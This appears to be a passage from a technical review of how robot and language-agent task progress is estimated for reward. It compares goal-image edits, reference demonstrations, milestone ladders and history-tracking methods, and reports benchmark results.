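Robot policies provide a clearer comparison, though they use the goal image to specify the task rather than to score the result. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tested a trained policy called GR-MG on CALVIN, a simulated set of tabletop tasks. It completed 73.1% of single steps with text and a generated goal image, and 59.0% with text alone. For sequences of five steps, the rates were 30.9% and 0.2%. Some of that gap may arise because GR-MG was built to rely on both inputs. The paper also cites an earlier policy, MUTEX, which reached 61.6% with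 images alone, 59.2% with both and 50.1% with text alone.

### Generated goal images

A person can create the goal image by finishing the task once by hand and photographing the result, or by taking the last frame of a demonstration, but would have to do so again when the scene changes much. An image editor can instead alter the first camera view to show the finished task. *GIFT* (2026) prompts an image generator for two side-by-side images, with the current view on the left and the same view after the task on the right.

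*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) adds more checks. Its first stage finds the relevant objects in the starting view, records which of them should move, and writes a description of the required final state with a list of visual tests. GPT Image 2.5 then edits the picture, and a review stage repairs it if necessary. The method uses no demonstrations and no simulator information about where the objects should end up.

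Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much the quality of the edit matters. Their own method, SGE-Goal, first marks where the object is and where it should end up, and only then draws the finished scene. A penalty during training discourages changes outside the marked areas. They gave pictures from different sources to two policies that they did not retrain, and counted successful single steps on CALVIN:

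| Source of the goal image | GR-MG | GHIL-Glue |
|---|---|---|
| True picture of the finished step | 73.6% | 39.0% |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 8.0% |
| The editor behind SGE-Goal, without its training | 50.3% | 2.6% |

GR-MG performed as well with the best generated goal images as with real ones. GHIL-Glue still did noticeably better with real images, so a generated goal image that works well enough for one policy may not for another.

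GR-MG succeeded more often with generators whose images showed the right object in the right place. Across nine generators, the rank correlation with success was about 0.9 for each of these qualities and only 0.25 for photorealism. On a second benchmark, designed to predict results on real robots, Gemini 3 Pro Image had only slightly more successes than SGE-Goal, 12 to 10 in 96 attempts. It is therefore unclear which editor is best, particularly as newer ones are already in use.

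Generated pictures can also drift. In a five-step task, the edited picture of each finished step becomes the starting picture for the next edit, so an object moved by mistake in one picture stays out of place in all the later ones. With Gemini's pictures, GR-MG completed 4.4% of five-step sequences, below the roughly 10% expected if each step had succeeded independently at the single-step rate of 63.3%. With SGE-Goal's pictures, GR-MG completed 30.9%, above the 21% that the same calculation predicts.

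None of these tests used a generated picture as a reward, and a bad edit could do more harm there. A policy given a picture of the wrong mug on the rack will probably fail, and a correct success test will record the failure. But if the same picture defines the reward, the robot learns to hang the wrong mug and its attempts count as successes. A reward based on a generated goal image therefore needs a success check that doesn't depend on that image.

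### Where goal images fail

Many tasks have more than one acceptable result. If the rack has four pegs and the goal image shows the mug on the leftmost one, hanging it on any other peg completes the task but doesn't match the image. The designer can supply several goal images and compare against the nearest, which VIP's definition of a goal allows. But the number of images grows quickly, since two different mugs can hang on four pegs in 12 ways, not counting the directions each handle can face. A VLM can use the instruction to accept the other pegs, but then the image alone no longer defines success.

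A match can also depend on things unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues list sensitivity to changes in viewpoint, robot body, object appearance and scene layout as a weakness of visual goals. If someone moves the rack 10 centimeters, the goal image still shows the mug hanging at the rack's old position. A goal image edited from the current starting view avoids this problem, but Chatterjee and colleagues report that large changes in viewpoint and objects that hide parts of themselves remain difficult for their editor.

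Some results aren't visible. A tight screw can look exactly like a loose one, so a correct comparison of the two pictures returns 0. Better cameras help only if tightening changes something a camera can record. Tan and colleagues propose adding touch, to sense force during an insertion, and sound, to detect the click of a latch.

Other tasks are defined by what the robot does along the way. If the instruction is to scrub a test tube and put it back, a tube that already looks clean may look the same afterward. The start and goal images are then identical, and correct comparisons contradict each other. Before the robot has moved, the start estimate is 0 and the goal estimate is 1. The averaged recursion settles at 0.5, while the version that weighs disagreement stays at 0. Each would give the same value again after the robot had scrubbed the tube and put it back.

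## What do reference demonstrations and milestones add?

Images of the start and the goal fix two points on the progress scale, while a demonstration with a progress label on every frame fixes many more. An estimator can then place an observation among these points instead of adding up every change since the start.

Suppose a reference video of the mug task has 11 labeled pictures, spaced 0.1 apart. If the estimator picks the nearest one, its error is at most 0.05. That is true of the 400th observation as well as the first, while in the earlier example 400 summed judgments left the total about 0.8 too high. The estimator can do better still by judging where the observation lies between two neighboring pictures with labels pⱼ and pⱼ₊₁. If it lies a fraction δ of the way from one to the next, progress is

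p = pⱼ + δ(pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ).

For example, if one picture shows the handle lined up (0.6) and the other shows it on the peg (0.9), a handle a third of the way between them has a progress of 0.7. Misjudging δ by 0.2 changes the result by only 0.06, because the error is multiplied by the 0.3 gap between the two pictures. In a comparison that spans the whole task, the same mistake would change the result by 0.2.

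The weakness of matching is that a wrong match can put the estimate far from the true value. The method matches each picture separately, so the error disappears at the next one unless the method stores it. Matching therefore tends to produce occasional large errors, unlike summing, where small errors build up.

### Examples in the prompt

The simplest way to use a reference is to include it in the VLM's input. Ma and colleagues did this with GVL, which prompts a VLM for the completion percentage of each frame in a shuffled video. The reference is another shuffled video with the correct percentages filled in. These percentages are time labels.

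Ma and colleagues tested the idea on 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing three gears from a board. Each task had two test videos, recorded by people steering the robot. Without an example, the median VOC, which measures how well predicted progress follows frame order, was 0.12, and a little over 60% of the videos had a positive VOC. One example of the same task raised the median to 0.37 and the positive share to 90%. On 13 tasks with plenty of recordings, they tried up to five examples, or 150 pictures in all, and the average VOC kept rising. Still, a median of 0.37 is low for successful demonstrations, whose frames should be fairly easy to put in order.

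A video of a person doing the same task also helped, as did examples from other tasks. An example from another task contains no pictures that match the current scene, so fixed points on the scale can't explain the whole benefit. The VLM may also learn from the example how to spread its percentages over a video.

Zhai and colleagues trained VLAC so that, besides the two pictures it compares, it can use a video of a robot or a person doing the task and a picture of the start of the current attempt as references. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's VOC and the matching score for reversed videos. VLAC had not trained on any of the datasets in the table.

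| Test videos | No reference, forward | No reference, reversed | One reference, forward | One reference, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Dobb-E, camera on the gripper | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| RH20T | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| EgoDex, human hands | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| RoboFAC, successes | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| RoboFAC, failures | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

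The reference helped most where VLAC had done worst. On Bridge and DROID, which were part of VLAC's training data, VOC was already above 0.9 and barely changed. RoboNet's recordings have no written instructions, and VLAC produced no usable ranking of their frames without a reference. With a reference, VOC was 0.59. The estimator can therefore use a reference to identify the task as well as to judge progress.

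Better ordering did not clearly make failures easier to recognize. The reference made VLAC's curves more orderly on failed attempts too, so the gap in forward VOC between successes and failures shrank slightly, from 0.46 to 0.42. But the gap in the share of steps that VLAC judged to be backward widened, as that share rose from 22% to 35% on failures and only from 14% to 20% on successes. GVL's success-detection results were similarly mixed, since giving it one example made false successes rarer but didn't help the detector find more of the real ones.

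### Finding the matching step

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress in two steps. The model receives a single picture of the current state and a demonstration, which is either a series of key pictures with progress values or a list of written steps. It first finds the closest step in the demonstration. It then compares the picture with that step alone, classifies the robot as before, at or past it, and adjusts the score. In an example of a robot stacking plates, the model matched the scene to the seventh demonstration picture, classified the robot as slightly behind it, and gave a score of 76%, compared with a label of 80%.

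A VLM with 3 billion parameters was trained on 25,000 worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on another 20,000. The reward for naming the right step counted twice as much as the reward for an accurate score. This makes sense because adjusting the score well can't make up for matching to the wrong part of the task.

The test set has 3,325 pictures from 240 robot recordings, all of tasks the model had not trained on. The demonstration and the current picture come from the same camera position in some cases and from different positions in others. In the table, error is the distance between scores and labels (lower is better), and order is the rank correlation between them.

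| Model | Error, same camera | Error, different camera | Order, same camera | Order, different camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM, 3B | 10.3 | 15.2 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

ProgressLM started from the model in the last row, so the difference between the two comes from training. Ordering and error are both worth measuring, because changing the camera raised GPT-5's error by 40% without affecting how well it ordered the pictures.

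The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues asked untrained VLMs to follow the two steps. With a different camera, Qwen3-VL 8B's ordering score improved from 0.61 to 0.77, but its error rose from 25.2 to 30.4. The 4B and 32B versions also ordered the pictures better but had slightly higher error. This may be because a model that picks the nearest step gives a rounded score, which puts pictures in the right sequence without placing them accurately. Qwen2.5-VL 32B, however, improved on both measures.

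Written demonstrations were harder to use than pictures. ProgressLM's error was 13.8 with pictures and 21.2 with written steps, and its order score fell from 0.90 to 0.64. A written step usually describes an action, and the same action can occur at different stages. In one task, the robot handles the lid of a pot both before and after it takes out a pumpkin. To tell the two moments apart, the model has to infer from the steps in between whether the pumpkin is still in the pot.

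ProgressLM can also answer that no score is possible. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used an image editor to recolor, swap or remove the main object in a picture, or changed the object named in the written steps. Human reviewers kept only 23.5% of the edited pictures. Most VLMs gave these mismatched cases a score anyway, while ProgressLM usually recognized them. But ProgressLM also rejected some valid pictures. It rejected 0.1% of them with the same camera and 11.7% with a different camera, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5. A high detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of valid pictures rejected. InternVL3.5 38B, for example, was fairly good at spotting mismatches, but it also rejected 37% of valid pictures when the demonstration consisted of pictures.

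### Withholding reward when the match is weak

When an observation matches nothing in the reference, *RARM* keeps the last progress value and gives no reward.

RARM cuts one successful demonstration into overlapping clips of five frames and gives each clip a progress value based on its position in time. It compares the robot's most recent frames with every clip. Since the best match can be anywhere in the demonstration, the robot can move more slowly than the person did, or pause. The match raises the robot's progress only if it is close enough and lies further along than any match accepted so far. The reward is 1 each time progress rises and 0 otherwise.

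What counts as close enough varies by clip, because a distinctive movement attracts higher similarity scores than an uneventful one. For clip j, RARM finds mⱼ, the highest similarity between that clip and any clip in the same demonstration, and sets the threshold at

δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5.

Setting it requires no failed attempts. The network that measures similarity also learned without robot data, from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles.

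In one comparison between a successful and a failed attempt to fold cloth, the threshold reduced the failed attempt's reward from 1.89 times that of the successful attempt to half. Under the same rule of 1 point per new high, the failed attempt's reward was 0.97 times the successful attempt's with GVL, 0.88 times with Robometer and 0.84 times with Robo-Dopamine. But this is a single pair of attempts, and the rule counts every new high equally, however small. Small random errors in an estimator's scores can therefore add many points to a failed attempt even if the scores stay low.

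The rule prevents the robot from earning reward by repeating progress it has already made. If it drops the mug at 0.6 and picks it up again, it earns nothing until it passes 0.6. The stored value is the furthest point the robot has reached, so it stays at 0.6 even while the mug is on the floor. A false match is also permanent. If RARM wrongly accepts a match at 0.95, the robot gets almost no further progress reward, even if it then does everything right.

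The total reward doesn't measure progress either, because a small rise earns as much as a large one. A robot earns 20 points if it passes through 20 clips one at a time, but only 1 if it jumps straight to the last. In the simulated experiments, success added 5 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.5, which gives the robot some incentive to take the quicker route.

After 90 training attempts on a real robot, a policy trained with RARM's reward folded a shirt in 25 of 30 tests, compared with 7 for a policy trained only on success and failure and 9 for one trained with Robometer. When one arm had to hand a container to the other, the counts were 23, 14 and 5, in the same order. However, an operator recorded success or failure at the end of each training attempt, so training didn't rely on RARM to detect whether the task was finished.

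### The robot's own successes

A recorded demonstration stays the same while the policy changes. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its references from the policy's latest attempts. In each round of training, the environment reports which attempts succeeded. The video network V-JEPA 2 turns each attempt into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups similar successes. The center of each group becomes a reference.

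The method allows for more than one way to do a task. If the robot has to put soup and cheese in a basket, some attempts may begin with the soup and others with the cheese. The method compares a failed attempt with whichever group is closer.

Successful attempts get a reward of 1. For a failed attempt, let d be the distance to the nearest center, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which d exceeds the average for all the failures. With the settings that worked best, the reward is

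0.8 / (1 + eᶻ).

A failure at the average distance gets 0.4, and one a standard deviation closer gets 0.58. These scores are relative to the other failures, so a typical failure would get about 0.4 whether none of the failed attempts touched the mug or all of them dropped it at the last moment. That is acceptable in training, where the policy learns from differences between attempts in the same group, but the scores can't be compared between rounds. Only the score of 1 for success is fixed, and the environment supplies it.

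On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the starting policy had been trained on one demonstration per task and succeeded 48.9% of the time. Training with SRPO raised this to 99.2%. To find out whether the robot's own successes mattered, Fei and colleagues replaced them with 50 fixed expert demonstrations per task. On one group of tasks, the policy then needed about 1.4 times as many training steps and leveled off at a lower success rate. In another version, they compared each failure with the single nearest success instead of a group center. This made little difference at first, but the policy fell behind later, once it had found more ways to succeed.

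The method needs some successful attempts to compare the others with. Fei and colleagues sample attempts in groups of eight, and on the longest tasks the starting policy succeeded 17.3% of the time. At that rate, 22% of groups would contain no successes.

They also tested the progress curves on 700 successful and 300 failed attempts. On the successes, progress had a rank correlation of 0.998 with time, and the successes were far apart from the failures. But the method used different references for successes and failures. For a success, it compared the video so far with the complete video of the same attempt, and rescaled the result so that the closest point became 1. For a failure, it used group centers from other attempts. The successes were therefore bound to end up close to their reference, so the test doesn't show how well the method would separate new successes from new failures.

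### Milestones for language agents

Zhao and colleagues use references outside robotics, for language agents that act in simulated worlds by reading and writing text. ALFWorld consists of household chores, and ScienceWorld is based on school science. For each task, a language model reads the instructions and one successful attempt, then writes an ordered list of 4 to 10 milestones between the start and the finish. Each milestone must describe a state, rather than an action, that can be confirmed from the agent's record. This avoids the problem with the pot lid, since "the pumpkin is on the plate" is true at only one stage.

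Each milestone also gets a fixed coordinate. The ladder for one task gives 0.10 for seeing the cup, 0.25 for picking it up and 0.40 for reaching the sink with it. A second model, the World Potential Model, later reads the record of a new attempt and chooses the milestone that fits best. It is given the ladder but not the demonstration. The coordinate of the chosen milestone is the progress score, so an agent that has picked up the cup stays at 0.25 until it reaches the sink. The coordinates come from a language model's judgment of how much each milestone is worth, so they at least don't depend on the pace of the demonstration.

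Zhao and colleagues tested seven pretrained models without any further training. Asked which of two records showed more progress, the models were right 92.5% of the time on average. Asked to place one record on the ladder, they were right 74.7% of the time. It would be easy to conclude that models are much better at comparing than at placing, but the two tests differ in several ways:

- **Chance.** Guessing gives 50% on pairs, but only 20% on the ladder in ALFWorld and 15.3% in ScienceWorld. If 0 stands for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, the averages become 0.85 and 0.69.
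- **Number of decisions.** A pair requires one comparison, while a place on the ladder has to be right relative to several milestones. Four independent comparisons that are each 92.5% accurate would all be correct only 73% of the time.
- **Close calls.** The pair test left out ties, and in ALFWorld it also left out pairs whose progress differed by 0.12 or less. The ladder test had no such filter, so it could include records that fell just short of a milestone.
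- **Size of the error.** Choosing the neighboring milestone counts as wrong, just like choosing one at the other end of the ladder.

The correct answers on the ladder are also less certain. Zhao and colleagues counted a milestone as reached once a new attempt had the same value on the environment's own measure of progress as the expert had at that milestone. They didn't check whether the milestone's description was true. In ALFWorld, the progress measure depends on how many steps a planner would still need. An agent could be as close to finishing as the expert was when holding the cup, without holding the cup, and a model that correctly judged the milestone unreached would be marked wrong.

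Still, comparing and placing seem to be partly separate skills. MiMo-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 30B were almost equal on pairs, at 95.0% and 94.0%, but scored 60.7% and 86.7% on the ladder. Both took the same tests, so differences in chance levels or labels can't explain this. A model chosen for its accuracy on pairs could therefore give poor absolute scores. But imperfect placement can still be useful, since agents trained with these scores did better than agents trained on success alone.

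### Other methods, other scenes and slow demonstrations

A single reference shows only one way of doing a task. If a robot finds a new way to hang the mug, RARM gives it no progress reward until the scene looks like the demonstration again. In one test, the researchers pushed the robot's arm aside during simulated attempts. The success rate of the policy trained with RARM fell from 95.6% to 90.9% after a push of 5 centimeters and to 48.2% after 20 centimeters, while that of the policy trained with Robometer fell from 48.8% to 23.7%. This is good evidence that a policy trained with RARM can recover from a disturbance, but weaker evidence about a different method of doing the task, because the robot could succeed by returning to the route it had learned.

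Milestones let an agent choose how to reach each one but still impose an order. Suppose "the cup is clean" comes before "the shelf is clear", and an agent clears the shelf first. Choosing the earlier milestone ignores the cleared shelf, while choosing the later one gives credit for a cup that is still dirty.

A demonstration alone doesn't show which differences from it matter. ProgressLM is trained to withhold a score when an object has been recolored. RARM is more tolerant. On a simulated pulling task, policies learned about as well when the reference showed an object with a different shape and color, and also when a video generator had made the reference from a starting picture and an instruction. This tolerance is useful if any mug will do, but it is a fault if the instruction is to hang the blue one.

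References with time labels also reflect the pace of the person who made them. Using one demonstration for every attempt removes the conflict between labels by giving each state a single value, but that value depends on which demonstration the designer picks. The lined-up mug from the earlier example is at 0.5 in the quick demonstration and 0.8 in the slow one. RARM's reward ignores the size of each rise, but a slow stretch contains more clips and so offers more chances to earn a point. In the slow demonstration, gripping the mug takes up 68% of the frames and would account for about that share of the available reward. ProgressLM reduces the problem by assigning values to key steps and using time only to fill in between them.

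The moment of completion is still hard to identify. If the gripper opens in the last two frames of a demonstration, most of the final five-frame clip shows it closed. If clips start one frame apart, the previous clip shares four of those five frames. RARM and SRPO avoid relying on such fine distinctions by taking the success signal from an operator or the environment. Zhao and colleagues' ladder includes a completion milestone, but their accuracy figures combine all the milestones, so the rate of false completions is unknown.

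Repetition causes a different mistake. A reference video of a robot hanging three mugs contains three reaches that look nearly the same, at progress values of about 0, 0.33 and 0.67. If RARM matches the robot's first reach to the third reach in the video, it counts two mugs as hung while they are still on the counter, and then gives no progress reward when the robot hangs them.

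## What if the current picture does not show how much has been done?

RARM's mistake with the three mugs can happen in any task where pictures from different stages look alike. Suppose a robot has to move three scoopfuls of coffee from an opaque bag to an opaque jar, and the empty scoop lies beside the jar at the start and after each scoopful. The picture is the same all four times, although progress is 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

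Comparing the current picture with a goal image can't show how far the robot has got. The goal image shows a jar with an empty scoop beside it, which matches all four moments, so a correct comparison returns a progress of 1 before the robot has moved. A success detector that receives one picture has the same limitation, because its output must be the same at all four moments. If the output is yes, the attempt ends with the jar still empty, and if it is no, the attempt never counts as a success. A better model or a sharper camera doesn't help, since the picture doesn't show the number of scoops.

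Even without repetition, the current picture can fail to show progress. The result of a step may be out of sight, for example after a robot has salted a pot and put the lid back on. A later step may also undo an earlier one. If the instruction is to carry a block to a mat and back, the finished scene looks like the start.

### History and context

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, distinguish the history of an attempt from the context an estimator needs. The history is everything the cameras have recorded so far. The context is the fact from that record, such as "two scoops are already in the jar", that determines progress when combined with the current picture. The same history supplies different context at different moments, so an estimator has to interpret the history as well as store it.

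They describe three settings that can all occur under one instruction to move each red block onto a green mat and back to its original place, one at a time, from left to right.

| Setting | Example | Context needed |
|---|---|---|
| State Recall | the robot carries a block back from the mat | where the block came from |
| Sequence Tracking | the middle block is moving | whether the left block has finished its round trip |
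| Recurrence Disambiguation | the gripper is just about to put a block down, or has just done so | how many times this has happened, and whether the current one is still under way |

An estimator that receives only the instruction and the current picture can't avoid error when moments that look the same differ in progress. If two such moments are equally common and their progress differs by δ, any single answer is off by at least δ/2 on average. For the three moments after a scoop, the best single answer is 0.67, which is off by 0.22 on average.

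### Carrying the history forward

The most direct approach is to give the estimator the whole video. But models usually receive a limited number of frames, so a brief event can fall between them. If an event takes up L of a video's t frames and the model receives B frames chosen at random, the chance that none of them shows the event is (1 − L/t)ᴮ. For example, if tipping the scoop takes half a second of a 30-second video, the chance of missing it is 87% with 8 frames and 12% with 128.

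Long inputs can also reduce accuracy. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained on full videos and the other on short snippets plus a written record of earlier events. On first-person videos from Ego4D, the full-video version fell further behind as the videos got longer.

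R²VLM is the version with the written record. Every two to four seconds, it receives four new frames, the instruction and the text it wrote last time. It updates this text, which lists the steps of the task and marks the completed ones, and then gives a score based on the share of steps completed. For the jar, the record would list two scoops as done and one as remaining. R²VLM can also revise the list of steps, as it did in one example when the video showed someone washing spinach. *ARS* (2026) uses a related record, a timeline of task events that it checks against the video before drawing a progress curve. People can read and check such records, but any fact the model fails to write down is lost.

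REMORA, the estimator in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, stores its history as numbers in eight memory slots per camera. For each new frame, it computes a candidate memory C and a set of weights G between 0 and 1, and blends the candidate with the old memory:

Mₜ = (1 − G)Mₜ₋₁ + GC,

followed by a rescaling step. Weights near 0 keep the old memory and weights near 1 replace it. The memory has a fixed size, so the cost per frame doesn't grow during an attempt. However, training doesn't pass errors at later frames back through the memory to earlier ones. The model therefore gets no direct training signal for storing a fact that it will need only 20 seconds later.

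In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) carry progress forward as a single number, the model's previous estimate. The model also receives the instruction, the first frame and several recent frames. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and returns a score from −100 to 100. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 a simpler prompt with the previous and current pictures and the previous estimate as a percentage, and asked for the current percentage.

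The previous estimate can act as a count. If it is 33% and the robot empties another scoop, the model can raise it to 67%. But the estimate can't record where a block came from. Adding the first frame to the prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini didn't improve the policies trained on their scores. That test used ten simple Meta-World simulator tasks that need little memory, so it doesn't show whether a longer history would help with repeated actions.

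### How the previous estimate can bring drift back

When each estimate builds on the last, errors can accumulate as they do in summed deltas. Suppose a model gives weight w to its previous estimate plus the change it detects, and weight 1 − w to what the current picture shows on its own. If every detected change is 0.01 too high and the picture alone gives the right score, the error settles at

0.01w / (1 − w).

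The error settles at 0.01 when w = 0.5 and at 0.09 when w = 0.9. At w = 1 it never settles, and it reaches 1.0 after 100 steps. In the coffee task, the picture gives no usable score, so the model must rely almost entirely on its previous estimate. Drift is therefore hardest to avoid in the tasks that most need memory. Tan and colleagues counter drift by comparing each state with the start and the goal, but in the coffee task those two pictures look the same.

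Schroeder and colleagues warn Gemini in its prompt that the previous estimate may be wrong and that progress can fall. They leave the previous estimate out of 30% of their own model's training examples so that the model also learns to judge progress without it. This should make the model rely less on the estimate, but it doesn't directly teach the model to recognize a wrong one.

The training videos include attempts that go wrong, so the model sees examples of falling progress. In simulation, the progress labels depend on how far the gripper is from the object and how far the object is from its goal. Schroeder and colleagues rescale these distances within each attempt so that the closest point gets a progress of 1. As the formula is written, even a failed attempt would reach 1 at its closest point, which would make a progress of 1 a less reliable sign of success.

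R²VLM is trained more directly to correct its errors. During reinforcement learning, the model works through a video using the record it wrote itself, including any mistakes. If eₜ is the size of its error after snippet t, one part of the reward is proportional to eₜ₋₁ − eₜ. A model whose error falls from 20 points to 5 gets a positive reward. Over a video, these terms sum to roughly the first error minus the last, so on their own they would favor starting with a bad estimate and then correcting it. A separate reward for accuracy after each snippet discourages this. The correction reward also ranges from −1 to 0.8, so the penalty for a large increase in error can be greater than the reward for an equally large decrease.

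On ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, removing the correction reward raised R²VLM's average error from 2.19 to 2.42 points out of 100 and lowered its accuracy at judging whether the task was complete from 98.8% to 97.8%. The gain is modest, and ALFRED is much easier for R²VLM than the real video in Ego4D, where its average error was 19.25 points.

### Giving models the right context

To measure how much missing context matters, Zhang and colleagues selected 24 robot tasks in which the current picture doesn't show how much has been done, and five episodes of each. They divided the 120 episodes into 552 steps and tested five progress models, first with the whole episode and the instruction for the whole task. The models didn't necessarily use every frame. Robometer, for example, reduces the video up to that point to eight frames.

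In the second test, each model received only the clip of the current step, with an instruction that included the context. People wrote these instructions and marked where each step began and ended. The researchers then placed the model's score for the step on the full scale, starting from either the true progress at the start of the step or the model's own estimate at the end of the previous one. The table gives average errors in points out of 100.

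| Model | No context | Context, true starting point | Context, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM, 3B | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Robometer, 4B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2 4B | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC, 8B | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

Without context, all five models' predictions were far from the true progress. In one episode, predicted progress reached 78% when only one of three tubes was in the rack. In another, it barely changed over eight presses of a button. The right context and starting point reduced the errors by 77% to 82%.

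Much of that reduction comes from the human annotations. The episodes have 4.6 steps on average, so knowing the current step narrows progress to a range of about 22 points. If steps have equal shares and progress rises steadily, always answering the middle of the range would give an average error of about 5 points without looking at any frames. The models' errors were between 3.4 and 6.7 points. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models had lost track of which step they were on, but weaker evidence that they judge progress well within a step.

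The last column shows how drift returns. If a model scores every finished step as only 80% complete, its estimate for each new step starts too low and the shortfalls add up. In this version, ProgressLM put nearly every moment in the right order, with its rank correlation with time rising from 0.74 to 0.99, but it still gave the wrong level of progress, and its error fell by only 7%.

ProgressCompass replaces the human annotator with general-purpose VLMs. One VLM plans the steps, describes the current one and predicts how the scene should change when it is done. Robometer, with no further training, scores the frames since the step began. When the step appears finished from these scores, a second VLM checks one frame each from the start, the middle and the proposed end. A text-only model keeps the record and moves to the next step only if the second VLM accepts. Progress is the number of accepted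 steps plus the score within the current step, divided by the total number of steps.

This lowered Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3. Withholding the predicted change from the second VLM raised the error to 17.5 and the number of episodes that stalled on an unconfirmed step from 7 to 40. The check also limits false advances. Suppose Robometer proposes an early finish in 10% of steps and the second VLM accepts 10% of those proposals. If steps are independent, about 5% of five-step episodes contain a false advance, compared with 41% without the check.

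However, accepted steps are permanent. If the robot later knocks a tube out of the rack, the record still counts it as inserted.

### Errors and recovery

ReSTEP, the benchmark released with REMORA, tests whether an estimator follows such setbacks. It contains 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames with mistakes, such as empty grasps and drops. Of the 263 episodes with mistakes, 245 come from the bottle task. Every episode ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether an estimator recognizes when a task ends in failure.

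Each stage has a fixed share of the progress scale, as in SARM's labels. During a mistake, the target falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below 0, and afterward it climbs toward the end of the stage. If progress has reached 0.5 at 0.002 per frame and a mistake lasts 50 frames, the target falls to 0.4. The fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, which may not match how much work was lost. Dropping an object, if marked as a ten-frame mistake, lowers the target by only 0.02, even if the robot has to start the stage again.

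The benchmark measures average error, rank correlation with the target, and two kinds of smoothness. Unlike VOC, rank correlation with the target doesn't penalize an estimator for correctly showing a setback. The smoothness measures use the second difference,

yₜ₊₁ − 2yₜ + yₜ₋₁,

which is 0 on a straight line. One averages its size, and the other averages its distance from the target's second difference. Because the target consists of straight segments, the two give almost the same results. An estimator that always returned 0.5 would do nearly perfectly on both, so they are useful only alongside the other measures.

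REMORA assigns a probability to each of 201 progress levels. If the probabilities peak at 0.33 and 0.67, the average of 0.5 matches neither peak, so REMORA picks the one closest to its previous estimate. This also feeds an earlier answer back into the next one, so a wrong choice can persist.

The table compares REMORA with a SARM model trained on the same targets. Roughness is the second smoothness measure, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

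| Task and estimator | Average error, points | Rank correlation | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 4.2 |
| Parcels, SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 12.9 |
| Bottles, REMORA | 3.31 | 0.959 | 5.7 |
| Bottles, REMORA using the median | 6.04 | 0.870 | 7.0 |
| Bottles, SARM | 3.47 | 0.978 | 16.6 |

The bottle task is a better test of recovery than the parcel task, because 25 of its 120 episodes contain a mistake, compared with only one of the 196 parcel test episodes. REMORA's average error was just 5% lower than SARM's, and SARM had the higher rank correlation. REMORA's clearest advantage is its smoother curves.

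On the bottle task, the error nearly doubled when the researchers used the median of the probabilities instead of the nearest peak. The value of the memory is less clear, because they tested it only on parcels. Replacing it with four consecutive frames raised the error from 1.10 to 1.49, but four frames spread over three seconds raised it only to 1.14. A task where the robot needs to remember something for longer would be a better test.

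### History in a repeated insertion task

Xu and colleagues add history to Robo-Dopamine 2.0 as grids of up to nine earlier frames. Each grid covers either the period before the two states being compared or the period between them. Querying the same model with these grids raised its average VOC from 0.967 to 0.986. Using larger grids, or more grids between the two states, did not raise it further.

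Part of this test gave the model a better history than a robot would have. For artificially altered frames, the grids came from the matching part of the original, successful recording, whereas during policy training they contained only the robot's own earlier observations.

In the repeated-insertion test, a real robot had to fit a block onto four pegs four times in a row. Xu and colleagues ran 20 trials, or 80 insertions, per policy. The table shows how many insertions succeeded for each reward model used in training.

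| Reward model's training data | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| No altered frames | 46 | 67 |
| With altered frames | 50 | 71 |

A policy trained only with a reward after each insertion succeeded 48 times. Progress rewards without history therefore made little difference, but adding history led to 21 more successes in both versions. On three simulated tasks that don't repeat an action in this way, history raised average success by 2.9 and 6.2 percentage points. Each version had only one training run, so chance could explain some of these differences, but the gain on the repeated task is large.

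The comparison with the goal image still receives no history, so it can return 1 after the first of the four insertions, when the block sits on the pegs just as it does in the goal image. In the experiment, a separate signal rewarded each insertion, so this error couldn't produce a false success.

### Success verdicts, delay and computation

A success detector that has access to history can check that every required step has happened. Zhang and colleagues tested this by cutting videos short, so that every visible action was correct but the task was unfinished. TOPReward's progress curve was off by 50.3 points on average, Robometer's by 32.7 and ProgressCompass's by 7.3. The evidence is limited, since they made only 15 altered examples across this and two other kinds of mismatch.

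Even when a model keeps a record of what has been done, a low progress error doesn't guarantee that it can tell whether a task is complete. R²VLM's training rewards it for returning 100 when the task is complete and any other score when it isn't. A version trained only by reinforcement learning, without worked examples, had an average progress error of 7.2 points on ALFRED but judged completion with only 49% accuracy. This accuracy measure weights finished and unfinished moments equally, so always answering "unfinished" would score 50%. The full version reached 98.8% on ALFRED but only 76.1% on Ego4D, slightly above GPT-5's 74.9%.

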